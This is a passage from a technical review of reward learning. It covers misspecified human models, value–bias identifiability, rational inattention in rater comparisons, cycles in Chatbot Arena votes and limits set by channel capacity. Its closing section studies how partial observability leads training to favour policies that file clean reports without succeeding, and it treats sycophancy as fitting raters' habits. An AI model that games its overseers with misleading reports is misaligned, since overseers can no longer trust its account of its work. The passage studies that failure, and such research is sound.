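No model of how people act will ever be perfect, so it matters whether small errors in the model lead to only small errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging and one encouraging theorem about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

A set of numbers, θ, describes the reward. The reward error is the squared distance between the true θ and the learner's estimate. The model error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model gives every action its true probability and becomes large when the model gives very low probability to actions the person often takes.

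The discouraging theorem applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing a steering angle. For any set of recorded actions and any model of the demonstrator, however small the limit on the model's error, there is a possible demonstrator within that limit whose most likely actions are the recorded ones. Yet the learner's estimate of this demonstrator's reward is off by more than half the largest possible error.

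Hong and colleagues illustrate this with a person who picks a number between 0 and 1, where θ near 0 means the person likes low numbers and θ near 1 means they like high ones. This person has θ near 0 but also an unusual liking for numbers in a tiny interval next to 1. The interval is so narrow that the learner's model of the person is almost exactly right. But if the only recorded choice is 1, the learner will conclude that θ is near 1. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice. The recorded actions would have to fall exactly where the model is wrong, and the person would hardly ever choose those actions.

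The encouraging theorem rules out such quirks with a condition called strong log-concavity. Plot the logarithm of an action's probability against a number in θ. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, by at least some fixed amount c. As the reward changes, an action may become more popular and then less popular, but it can't become popular again. If both the real demonstrator and the model meet this condition, then on average

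reward error ≤ (2 / c) × model error

where the model error counts only the situations the demonstrator actually gets into, with the reward the demonstrator actually has. Improving the model therefore lowers the limit on the reward error in proportion.

The condition can fail for ordinary behaviour. Hong and colleagues give a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. The condition also fails for complete feature neglect. A demonstrator who never notices a feature acts the same way whatever its weight, so the curve for that weight is flat, with no bend, and the encouraging theorem, as stated, doesn't apply. If the demonstrator notices the feature only slightly, c is close to zero and the limit becomes very loose.

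For false beliefs about dynamics, Hong and colleagues add a second limit:

model error ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × R_max / (1 − γ)² × error in the dynamics

With five actions, rewards within 1 and a discount of 0.9, this bound is 1,000 times the error in the dynamics, or 2,000 for one completely missed passage. But in such a task the noisy-rational model gives even the worst action a probability of at least about one in 2.4 billion, so the model error can't exceed about 22. This limit of 22 has the same weakness as Rane and colleagues' formula, and designers would still have to multiply it by 2/c to bound the error in the reward.

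The simulations are more reassuring than the formulas. In three small grids, Hong and colleagues simulated demonstrators who underestimated the 30% chance of moving in an unintended direction. The reward error grew less than proportionally with the model error. The same false belief led to larger reward errors in one grid than in the others, but it also changed the demonstrator's behaviour more in that grid. The size of a false belief therefore matters less than how much it changes what people do. Hong and colleagues found a similar relationship in data from people playing a landing game.

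Other theoretical results are more negative. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that none of the standard models of behaviour is robust to a mistake about the dynamics or the discount factor. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) extends this result to a very wide class of models and to arbitrarily small mistakes.

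A tiny mistake about the discount can have a large effect. Suppose entering a room subtracts 98 points, each further step inside adds 2 and leaving adds 100. At a discount of 0.98 these amounts cancel, whether a person leaves at once or stays forever, so people with this discount behave the same with or without them. A learner that assumes a discount of 0.98 therefore can't tell whether the amounts belong in the reward. But if designers then train a system with a discount of 0.99 on a reward that includes them, staying in the room forever is worth −98 + 2 × 99 = 100 points. Multiplying all the amounts by 1,000 would preserve the cancellation at 0.98 and raise this value to 100,000.

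These results don't contradict Hong and colleagues, who assume that exactly one reward fits the demonstrator's behaviour best. That assumption rules out the ambiguity that causes the errors here. Whether it is reasonable depends on how designers restrict the reward. A reward with two or three weights on well-chosen features may be unable to represent these spurious rewards, whereas a large neural network can represent many.

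*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies exactly which mistakes the standard models tolerate. A learner that uses the noisy-rational model still ranks behaviours correctly if it misjudges how random a person's choices are, even if the randomness depends on the reward. A correct ranking isn't guaranteed under any other mistake. This fits the contrast between the tired rater and the clarity rater in the opening example. A learner that assumes perfect choices has no such tolerance.

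### Why behaviour alone can't separate values from mistakes

If possible construals or biases aren't listed in advance, a learner needs further assumptions to infer the right model of the demonstrator along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

A "planner" here is whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour, including every bias and blind spot. The learner observes the behaviour and tries to infer both the planner and the reward. But any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed behaviour.

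Some of the resulting explanations are absurd but fit Alice's behavior perfectly. She might have no preferences and follow a fixed routine. She might value each step for its own sake and choose flawlessly. She might also hate each step and always pick the worst option. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows what she would do in every situation.

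Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation in such cases. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. A few extra lines that run the planner on the reward turn any such program into a description of the behaviour. A few more lines turn that description into the absurd explanation "she follows this routine and wants nothing". So the absurd explanation is never much longer than the shortest one, at least in any reasonable programming language.

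They argue that the true explanation is probably much longer, because it has to specify the strength of every bias in every context. This part is a conjecture, supported by examples such as the anchoring bias. Irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to include the size of that difference.

Favouring simpler explanations doesn't rule out a reversed reward either. Replacing a reward with its opposite, and a planner that pursues rewards with one that avoids them, leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program. The table of Alice's walks omits one such explanation, in which Alice prefers fast food, doesn't know about the building and picks the shop she likes less whenever she thinks she has a choice. It gives the three walks a probability of 0.95, the same as the correct explanation.

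The consequences could be severe in principle. Whatever a machine does, some reward remains possible under which its loss is at least half the largest loss any policy could suffer under any reward. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learners need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, and that no amount of observation can supply these.

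People must use such assumptions when they judge each other, and their judgments often agree. Rane and colleagues gave their participants one by telling them that walkers always go to the preferred goal if they think they can reach it. Their joint learner relies on a similar assumption, that people plan sensibly within their construal. The impossibility proof therefore doesn't rule out inferring construals, but it does mean that designers have to decide in advance which kinds of mistake people might make, and they won't necessarily be able to tell from the data if they chose badly.

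### Learning the planner from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how few assumptions a learner needs. They represented the planner with a neural network and assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way across many similar tasks. They tried two ways around the impossibility proof. The first method learns the planner from tasks with known rewards, then uses it to infer the rewards in other tasks. The second method is given no rewards. It starts with a network trained to plan optimally, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together, which amounts to assuming that people are nearly rational.

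Shah and colleagues simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator in 14-by-14 grids. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations and some misjudged probabilities. Half of the 12 kinds also made random errors. The researchers scored each inferred reward by the percentage of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner could earn using it.

| What the learner assumes or learns | Average score |
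|---|---|
| Assumes optimal behaviour | 67.0% |
| Assumes noisy-rational behaviour | 79.7% |
| Learns the planner, with some known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns the planner, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
| Learns the planner, with neither | 2.6% |

Learning the planner worked better than assuming a fixed one, but the last row shows how much depended on the extra assumption. In new grids with the same rewards but different walls, the learner in that row predicted an optimal demonstrator's moves correctly 72% of the time, against 64% for the learner that started near optimal, even though the reward it had learned was almost worthless. This result illustrates the impossibility proof, and it means designers can't pick the right explanation of somebody's behaviour by checking which one predicts it best.

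The neural network also introduced its own errors. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planning algorithm scored 98.1%, while the two learning methods scored only about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that, with the networks of the time, this loss outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases. They recommended combining learning with what psychologists already know. Better networks should reduce the loss but would not remove the need for an assumption about how people plan.

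### When a known bias helps

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that simplification can sometimes help the learner rather than hinder it, provided the learner knows how the demonstrator is simplifying the task.

Behaviour reveals a reward only if a different reward would have led to different behaviour. In the paper's driving example, a driver who plans well merges between two cars in the same way whether or not they care a lot about speed, so the manoeuvre doesn't reveal this preference. A short-sighted driver merges normally if they don't care much about speed, but swerves off the road to overtake if they do. A learner that accounts for the short-sightedness can therefore infer whether the driver cares a lot about speed.

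Chan and colleagues simulated this with four possible rewards. The driver's actions revealed almost nothing about which reward was right when the driver planned seven steps ahead, but they cut the learner's uncertainty by about half when the driver planned only three. In small random tasks, every bias they tried improved inference at some strength, except one based on how people perceive gains and losses. Random error can help too. A perfectly rational person always picks the better of two options, however small the difference, while a noisy-rational person picks it more often when the difference is larger, so their choices also reveal the size of the difference.

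This approach depends on the learner having a roughly correct model of the demonstrator. When Chan and colleagues' learner wrongly assumed noisy rationality, its conclusions were sometimes worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations. In one grid, a short-sighted demonstrator went to a nearby reward because it didn't plan far enough ahead to take account of a larger one further off, and the learner concluded that the larger one couldn't be worth much more. But an approximate model was often enough. A learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength usually beat one that assumed noisy rationality, and so did a learner that mistook one form of short-sightedness for another.

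Leaving something out of a construal is less likely to help the learner than short-sightedness was here, because it often makes behaviour depend less on the reward. If the learner knew for certain that Alice overlooks the building, her first walk would raise the probability that she prefers the bakery from 50% to 95%, and the other two would not change it. If she had known about the building and gone to the bakery all three times, the probability would have risen above 99.9%. A correct model of her construal prevents the learner from drawing the wrong conclusion from the last two walks, but it can't supply the information about her preference that those walks lack.

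## Theory: learning from comparisons made with limited attention

Alice's last two walks revealed little about her preference because she overlooked the way to the bakery. Similarly, if a rater doesn't notice how two answers differ, the label carries almost no information about which is better. Xing starts from the theory of rational inattention and works out what a learner infers from such labels.

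### From costly attention to a choice rule

Suppose a rater must choose between answers A and B without yet knowing the relevant evidence, such as whether a cited figure is right. The rater can investigate, but each unit of information takes effort worth κ. The theory measures information by how strongly the choice depends on the evidence, so a rater who picks A regardless of the evidence has used none.

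Let p(A) be how often the rater picks A overall, and p(A | evidence) how often the rater picks A when the evidence is of a particular kind. Making A slightly more likely in that case earns A's payoff but adds effort of κ × log [p(A | evidence) / p(A)]. Under the best strategy, payoff minus this added effort is the same for both answers. Otherwise the rater could gain by choosing one of them a little more often. Rearranging gives

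log odds of A, given the evidence = log [p(A) / p(B)] + (1/κ) × (payoff of A − payoff of B)

Matějka and McKay derived the formula for any number of options in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*. The term with p(A) and p(B) favours the option that looked better in advance. It vanishes when the options look alike beforehand, which leaves a Bradley–Terry formula with the payoff difference divided by κ. As information takes more effort to acquire, choices depend less on the payoffs and more on prior beliefs.

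Xing then adopts a simpler rule for every comparison:

log odds = η + β × Δ

Here Δ is the true difference in reward, β is the attention multiplier and η is the default term. This step is an assumption, because the derived formula describes choices only under one particular state of the evidence, and only for a rater who would sometimes pick either answer. A rater who already knew which answer was better would choose it. Xing also lets η include effects of order and layout unrelated to prior beliefs, and lets β and η vary freely from one comparison to the next.

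For the derivation to apply to feedback, the rater's payoff must also reflect the designers' criterion, which it may not if nobody checks the labels. The derivation takes κ as given, so it doesn't predict which comparisons will have a low multiplier.

### Close and hidden differences

Raters can now split almost evenly either because two answers differ little or because raters pay little attention to the difference. Suppose one pair of answers differs by 0.1 points and raters attend fully, so β is 1. Another pair differs by 5 points, but noticing the difference requires following a long calculation, and β is only 0.02. With no default, the log odds are 0.1 in both cases and raters choose the better answer 52.5% of the time. Full attention would raise this to 99.3% for the second pair and leave the first unchanged. A Bradley–Terry learner trained on only these labels infers a difference of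 0.1 for both.

Xing calls these cases "hard because close" and "hard because hidden", and advises designers to be especially suspicious of near-even splits on pairs that matter for safety. A fluent but subtly misleading answer is likely to produce such a split.

An even split can also come from a conflict between a person's own priorities. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) considers someone asked whether a runaway trolley should spare their own mother or a thousand strangers. The person may see everything relevant and still have no settled answer, and more attention wouldn't help, because both priorities are strong.

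The idea of separating value from difficulty is much older than reward learning. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, study a family of models in which the strength of a preference is the difference in value divided by a distance between the options. They illustrate it with a 1969 experiment by Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo, in which prison inmates in Michigan picked the larger of two rectangles. For the same small difference in area, the inmates were right 85% of the time when the shapes were similar, but only 67% of the time when they were less alike. In log odds, the multiplier on the difference in area was about 2.4 times as large for the similar shapes.

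Shubatt and Yang (2024) propose a theory of what makes a comparison complex. In their theory, for a given difference in value, options are easier to compare when they share features, and when one comes closer to being at least as good as the other in every respect. Two drafts that differ in one sentence should therefore be easier to judge than two essays that take different approaches but differ just as much in quality.

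### When a single score can fit the choices

In a Bradley–Terry model, the log odds of preferring answer A over B plus those of B over C must equal those of A over C, because B's score cancels out. Equivalently, the log odds must sum to zero around any loop of comparisons, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A.

Xing proves that this condition is sufficient as well as necessary. If every loop sums to zero, we can set one answer's score to zero and find any other answer's score by adding the log odds along a path between them. All paths give the same total, so the scores are consistent. Multiplying the log odds of every comparison by the same number keeps the loop sums at zero, but using different multipliers for different pairs generally does not.

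When the test fails, the method from *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) can still split the log odds into a part that fits a score and a "cyclic" remainder that circulates around loops. Majorities go in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, only when the cyclic part outweighs the rest, as Singh and Davidov (2026) point out in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*.

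The test also needs loops. A dataset with only two answers to each prompt has no loops within any prompt, so a learner can fit every pair's log odds exactly, whatever the raters attended to. Applying the test requires either collecting at least three comparisons among the same answers or pooling different prompts, which creates other problems.

### How correct majorities produce a wrong ranking

Xing gives an example in which, for each pair, most raters prefer the better answer, but the learner still gets the ranking wrong. Answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. The log odds for the better answer are e for A over B, e for A over C and 5e for B over C, where e is a small positive number. The multipliers are therefore e, e/2 and 5e.

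This might happen if B and C are nearly identical apart from one wrong figure, which is easy to spot when they are side by side, while A takes a different approach that raters struggle to compare with either.

The loop from A to B to C and back to A sums to e + 5e − e = 5e, so no score fits. The learner fits one anyway. Let C's score be 0, A's be x and B's be y, and suppose the learner has equally many labels for each pair. The best fit then matches the total number of wins that each answer actually received. For small e, the probability of a choice is about one half plus a quarter of its log odds, so matching A's wins and B's wins gives two equations:

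(x − y) + x = e + e, or 2x − y = 2e

−(x − y) + y = −e + 5e, or 2y − x = 4e

Doubling the equation for A and adding the equation for B gives 3x = 8e. So A's score is 8e/3, B's is 10e/3 and C's is 0, and the learner ranks B first.

The reversal also occurs without the approximation. With e = 0.4, solving the exact equations gives scores of about 0.98 for A and about 1.11 for B.

| Comparison | True difference | Multiplier | Raters choose the better answer | Fitted model predicts |
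|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

When every pair of answers gets the same number of labels, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their overall share of wins. Answer A wins 60% of its comparisons, while B usually loses to A but beats C so often that it wins 64% overall, so the fit ranks B above A. B scores this high because C's fault was easy for raters to notice next to B, and a system trained on these scores would learn to produce answers like B.

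The outcome depends on which comparisons the designers collect. In the small-e approximation, the learner would rank A first if it had more than twice as many labels for A against B as for each of the other pairs. Collecting more labels in the original proportions wouldn't help, because the scores above already assume unlimited data.

The reversal doesn't require attention to be especially erratic either. He and Natenzon prove that choices fit their distance model if and only if they are moderately transitive. If most people prefer A to B and B to C, the majority for A over C must then exceed the smaller of those two majorities, or all three must be equal. Xing's example narrowly fails this condition because A beats C by the same majority as it beats B. But raising the log odds of A over C from e to 1.1e satisfies the condition, and the learner still ranks B first.

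### Why more labels don't separate reward from attention

A richer model might seem able to recover the true rewards by estimating the multipliers and defaults along with them. Xing proves that comparison labels alone can't support this. For any candidate rewards and any multipliers, some set of defaults reproduces the choices exactly. The choices in the table have log odds of 0.4, 0.4 and 2, and all of these explanations fit them perfectly:

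| Rewards of A, B, C | Multipliers (A–B, A–C, B–C) | Defaults (A–B, A–C, B–C) |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 11, 1, 0 | 0.04, 0.036, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.4, 2.4, 3 |

The explanation in the last row reverses the true ranking and attributes every majority to defaults. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's result about demonstrators, that any reward can fit any behaviour given a suitable planner. More labels would determine the log odds more precisely, but all three explanations predict the same log odds, so a Bayesian learner would choose between them by its prior alone.

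Assumptions can narrow the range. If the designers can rule out defaults, for instance by randomizing the order and removing formatting, they can infer from the majorities that the ranking is A, B, C. They can also infer that A against C was the hardest comparison, because the true difference must be largest for that pair, yet its majority is no larger than the one for A over B and much smaller than the one for B over C. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) describes a similar inference from choices alone, but notes that choices cannot determine difficulty uniquely without further assumptions. The size of the differences remains unknown, as the first two rows show.

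The same obstacle arises in models without limited attention. *Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) notes that noisy choices never reveal preferences without an assumption about how the noise is distributed. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that, in a model where the noise in different options' values can be correlated, no number of pairwise choices can reveal those correlations. It therefore argues for asking people to choose the best of three options.

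### How many labels low attention requires

Now suppose the designers know the multiplier and there are no defaults, so that the majority is sure to be right in the long run. They still need many labels when attention is low. Xing shows that, for small effects, the information a label carries about the reward is proportional to the square of the multiplier. To find out which of two answers is better with an error rate of at most α, when their rewards differ by δ, the designers need at least

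n ≥ 4 × (1 − 2α)² / (β² × δ²)

labels. For a one-point difference and a 5% error rate, a slightly tighter version of this bound gives:

| Multiplier | Chance that one label is right | Labels needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 4 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 325 |
| 0.01 | 50.25% | 32,400 |
| 0 | 50% | no number is enough |

If raters' attention falls tenfold, the designers therefore need about a hundred times as many labels. A checker who takes twenty times as long as an ordinary rater but attends ten times as well gives them about five times as much information per hour. Xing extends the argument to learners that choose between many possible rewards and pick each question based on earlier answers. The total information in the labels limits these learners too, and choosing questions well can't make up for poor attention unless it also improves that attention.

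Choosing which pairs to ask about can make matters worse. Many selection methods tend to select pairs on which the current model predicts an even split, because under the Bradley–Terry model those labels give the most information about the difference in reward. If the split is even because no rater notices the difference, the labels are random and carry no information about the reward. A learner that follows this rule could use up its questions on the pairs its raters are least able to judge.

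The bounds are optimistic in that they leave out unknown defaults, which don't average out. If the better answer gains 0.1 in log odds from its quality but loses 0.2 from an unfamiliar layout, the majority will favour the worse answer, and more labels will only make the learner more confident in the wrong ranking.

### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing looked for failures of the loop condition in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. The items are the models, so each has one score across all prompts. Xing started with 57,477 votes on 64 models, dropped the ties (31% of votes), and kept pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models.

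The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total squared size of the log odds. Random variation in votes creates some apparent cycles even when a single score is correct. To estimate this effect, Xing fitted a Bradley–Terry model and used it to simulate 2,000 sets of votes. The average cyclic share in the simulations was 2.5%, and 95% of them had a share below 3.5%. Fewer than 1% had a share as high as the real one.

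This is decent evidence that the votes didn't come from a single score per model, but the misfit is small. The best set of scores loses about 0.0034 bits of information per vote, and only about 0.0013 after a rough correction for noise. Xing's theory predicted a loss of 0.0038 bits from the size of the cyclic part, close to the uncorrected figure. No individual triangle of models stood out after Xing accounted for the number of triangles.

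The result holds when the minimum is 50 or 200 votes per pair, though only narrowly at 50. It also depends on how one treats ties. Counting each tie as half a win for both models weakens the result, leaving a 6% chance that noise would produce it, and adding sparsely compared pairs makes it statistically insignificant. Xing plausibly suggests that the ties dilute the signal with uninformative labels, but a tie may also be an accurate judgment that two answers are equally good.

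Pooling across prompts is a more serious difficulty, because it can create cycles even when every voter is fully attentive. Suppose half the prompts are coding prompts, on which three models have rewards of 4, 2 and 0, and half are essay prompts, on which the models are equally good. Overall, the best model beats the middle one 69% of the time, and the middle one beats the worst at the same rate. If each model had a single score, these rates would imply that the best beats the worst 83% of the time, but the true figure is 74%. Differences between voters can have the same effect. Xing acknowledges that limited attention could explain the cycles but is not the only possible explanation.

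The platform may also affect how cyclic the votes are. *Inclusion Arena* (2025) describes a rival platform that collects votes inside real applications, and reports that its votes look less cyclic than Chatbot Arena's. The platform's developers made this comparison by eye, so it carries limited weight.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested a more specific prediction on a much larger dataset of 1.8 million Arena votes. The researchers gave related models their own multipliers, relative to unrelated models, and fixed the family relationships before looking at any votes. Without these restrictions, a free multiplier for every pair could fit almost any set of votes.

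| Relationship between the two models | Multiplier, ties dropped | Multiplier, ties kept |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.21 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.23 |
| Same lab, different generations | 1.12 | 1.13 |

A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted 70% win rate into 76%. In one example, the larger version of Meta's Llama 3 won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller one, compared with the 60.3% predicted from their results against other models. The effect remained when Bakshi and colleagues gave models separate scores for 20 prompt topics, though such broad topics can't remove every difference between prompts. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed a result in the same direction.

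Bakshi and colleagues see this as evidence against the attention explanation. They argue that near-copies should be hard to tell apart, so limited attention predicts less decisive votes between them. This objection applies to models that assume similar options are harder to compare, but Xing's model leaves the multipliers open. The rectangles suggest that people may notice a difference more easily when everything else is the same. In the 2025 data, similar wording predicted decisive votes better than similar meaning did, as one would expect if voters find it easier to compare answers that look alike.

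We can't tell from the votes whether that is the reason. Versions of one model also tied more often than unrelated models did (44% against 35%). Voters may differ in what they value, or the models may do well and badly on the same prompts. This hardly matters for the overall leaderboard, because most votes are between unrelated models and correcting for the multipliers barely changes the order.

It could matter more for reward models, which often learn from comparisons between two answers by the same language model. Bakshi and colleagues checked this in an older dataset of human preferences between summaries, where pairs from the same model had a multiplier of 1.17. The effect wasn't clear in the training portion alone, and they treat the question as open.

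### Response times and gaze

Other records of the rater's behaviour might reveal attention if labels can't. Xing examined this using data that Gabriela Tavares and colleagues collected in 2017 for a study of visual decisions. Across 31,854 trials, 25 people chose which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true difference between the options, which ranged from 0 to 3 levels in either direction. They also recorded how long each choice took and where people looked.

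People varied in how strongly the true difference affected their choices. The log odds rose by 0.45 per level for the least sensitive person and by 2.70 for the most sensitive, a sixfold range. At a difference of one level, the least sensitive person would choose correctly 61% of the time and the most sensitive 94%. If a preference dataset assigns different raters to different pairs, variation of this size would give the pairs different multipliers even if each rater were perfectly consistent. However, the measurement combines attention with eyesight and effort, so it doesn't show how much attention alone varies.

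A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer to the target, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

Gaze behaved like a default term. For a given true difference, each extra second spent looking at one bar rather than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, nearly as much as a one-level improvement. Looking longer at a bar may have made people more likely to choose it, but people may also look longer at an option they are already inclined to choose.

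Xing's experiment doesn't quite support the conclusion that response times let a designer distinguish a near-tie from a large difference that the rater failed to resolve. Every difference between the bars was visible, so slow responses identified pairs that really were close. The standard explanation of response times, which *ResponseRank* (2025) reviews, is that people accumulate evidence until they reach a threshold, and get there faster when one option is clearly better. A difference that the rater never notices can't speed up this process, so it could produce the same slow response as a near-tie, or a fast response if the rater gives up.

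Response times are better supported as a measure of how strongly people prefer one option to another when they do perceive the difference. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that response times that meet a simple condition can reveal preferences without any assumption about the distribution of noise. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that, in theory, when rewards are weighted sums of features, using response times makes the learner's error grow polynomially with the size of the rewards instead of exponentially. The error grows exponentially with choices alone because people almost always make the same choice when the difference is large. Neither result addresses differences that raters can't see, and judging bars for two seconds is very different from reading two long answers.

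### A limit from channel capacity

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, reaches a stronger conclusion by treating the person as a communication channel. What the person wants is first compressed into a judgment and then expressed as feedback. Each stage can carry only so much information, and the capacity C of the whole channel is that of the narrower stage. In the simplest case, the learner has to identify which of M equally likely targets the person has in mind, and its error rate is at least

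1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

with C in bits. For 1,024 possible targets, log₂ M is 10. A capacity of 3 bits then means an error rate of at least 60%, and 6 bits means at least 30%. The number of labels in the training data doesn't appear in the formula, and Cao concludes that more labels alone can't get past this limit.

This result is compatible with Xing's finding that enough labels eventually overcome any positive level of inattention, because the two concern different tasks. In Cao's model, each piece of feedback comes with a newly drawn target, and the learner must act on that one piece. Other examples can teach it how to interpret feedback but carry no information about the current target. A pairwise label holds at most one bit, so the formula gives an error rate of at least 80% even for a perfectly attentive rater. If the target stayed the same, ten well-chosen questions with reliable yes-or-no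 answers could identify it exactly.

Cao's limit therefore applies better to an assistant that must act on one short request from a new user than to a reward model trained on thousands of labels about a shared standard. In the second case, the information in separate labels adds up, as in Xing's bounds, so more labels help unless each one carries no information about what the model is meant to learn.

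Cao pairs this floor with an upper limit on the error that depends on the same capacity. The part due to capacity can be as large as √(C/2), where C is the capacity in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), and it doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. At 3 bits it is 1.02, which exceeds the maximum possible error of 1, so the upper limit is informative only when capacity is very low.

The paper also suggests an explanation for sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell people what they want to hear. Once a learner has extracted all the information about what people value, further training can improve its fit only by picking up patterns in how they judge. This is consistent with the clarity rater, whose labels a learner can predict perfectly without learning anything about correctness. But Cao leaves measuring capacity to future work, so the theory doesn't yet predict when a real dataset would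 reach that point.

### What one multiplier per comparison leaves out

The clarity rater from the opening example, who cares about correctness but attends only to clarity, is surprisingly hard to describe with an attention multiplier. The three pairs of answers would need these multipliers if there were no defaults:

| Comparison | True difference | Rater's log odds | Multiplier needed |
|---|---|---|---|
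| P over S | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q over S | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Q over P | 2 | −1 | −0.5 |

The rater's one steady habit looks like full attention in one case, no attention in another, and in a third a negative multiplier, which Xing doesn't allow. The model can still reproduce the rater's choices by setting every multiplier to 1 and adding a default that subtracts three points for each point of correctness. But this is an odd description of the choices, as if the rater noticed that an answer was correct and then penalized the answer for it.

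Such a default amounts to a fixed penalty for each answer, so it cancels around every loop. The loop test therefore can't detect the simplest kind of feature neglect, however many labels the designers collect. It is better at detecting raters whose attention shifts from pair to pair. The rater who compared household-budget answers by checking layout, then source, then total would prefer J to K, K to L and J to L, each time on the first cue that differed. If each choice had log odds of 2, the first two would imply log odds of 4 for J over L, so the choices would fail the test.

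Other guarantees about fit have the same limitation. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that Bradley–Terry learning exactly recovers the preference probabilities in the data if the preferred and rejected answers satisfy a certain independence condition. For the clarity rater, those probabilities describe the choices of someone who ignores correctness.

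The single multiplier comes from the way rational inattention prices information. Within a comparison, a bit of evidence about correctness takes as much effort as a bit about clarity, so the rater has no reason to learn about one and skip the other except for how much each affects the payoff. For real answers this is implausible. A rater can judge clarity by reading, while checking a calculation means doing it again. A more natural description would give each feature its own multiplier:

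log odds = η + β₁ × (true difference due to clarity) + β₂ × (true difference due to correctness)

The clarity rater then has β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0. These multipliers are easier to interpret but no easier to estimate from labels, because a learner can observe only the product of each multiplier and the weight the rater truly gives that feature.

Separate multipliers also matter for improving the labels. Xing advises designers to raise the multiplier on the comparisons that matter. If extra time or pay led the clarity rater to examine clarity twice as closely but still not check the facts, β₁ would rise to 2 and β₂ would stay at 0. The rater would then choose P, the clear but incorrect answer, over Q 88% of the time instead of 73%.

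## Theory: raters who judge what they cannot fully see

More time can't help raters who lack the evidence they need. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball. Watching more carefully makes no difference if this looks the same on video as grasping the ball.

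### Judging by expected value

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what a learner infers from such raters. In their model, the rater sees only part of what happened, such as a final report. The rater then forms a belief, which assigns a probability to each complete history that might lie behind the report, and uses it to average the true values of those histories:

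judged value = sum of (believed probability of a history × true value of that history)

The rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the rater's judged values in place of the true ones. A standard learner assumes the rater saw everything. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the learner recovers the judged value up to a constant, as long as the same history always looks the same to the rater. Training then favours whatever looks best to the rater. The same happens in direct preference optimization.

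Suppose success at a task is worth 10 points and failure 0. When a report mentions no problems, the rater believes there is an 80% chance that the task succeeded, so the rater values the report at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 points. One policy (a way of behaving) always produces such reports but never succeeds. Another visibly achieves a partial result worth 6 points. The rater chooses the first policy 88% of the time, but with full information would choose the second 99.8% of the time.

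The rater's belief may have been reasonable. Suppose an earlier version of the system succeeded in 80% of the cases where it gave a clean report. The rater undervalued each success by 2 points and overvalued each failure by 8, and these errors cancelled on average, because 0.8 × 2 = 0.2 × 8. But the learned reward gives every clean report 8 points, whether or not the task succeeded. Training the system on this reward can change the 80% success rate and make the rater's belief out of date.

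Lang and colleagues prove that the average judged value would equal the average true value if the rater knew exactly how the current system behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, a case they call unrealistic. Such a rater would value the first policy at 0 without reading any of its reports.

### Looking better and proving too much

A history's overestimation error is the amount by which its judged value exceeds its true value, and its underestimation error is the amount by which its judged value falls below its true value. Each error is zero when there is no such gap. Two more policies show how both errors matter. Both always succeed, but one files an ordinary clean report, while the other proves its success to the rater, which takes effort worth 1 point.

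| Policy | True value | Judged value | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean reports, no success | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Visible partial result | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Success with a clean report | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Success with proof | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

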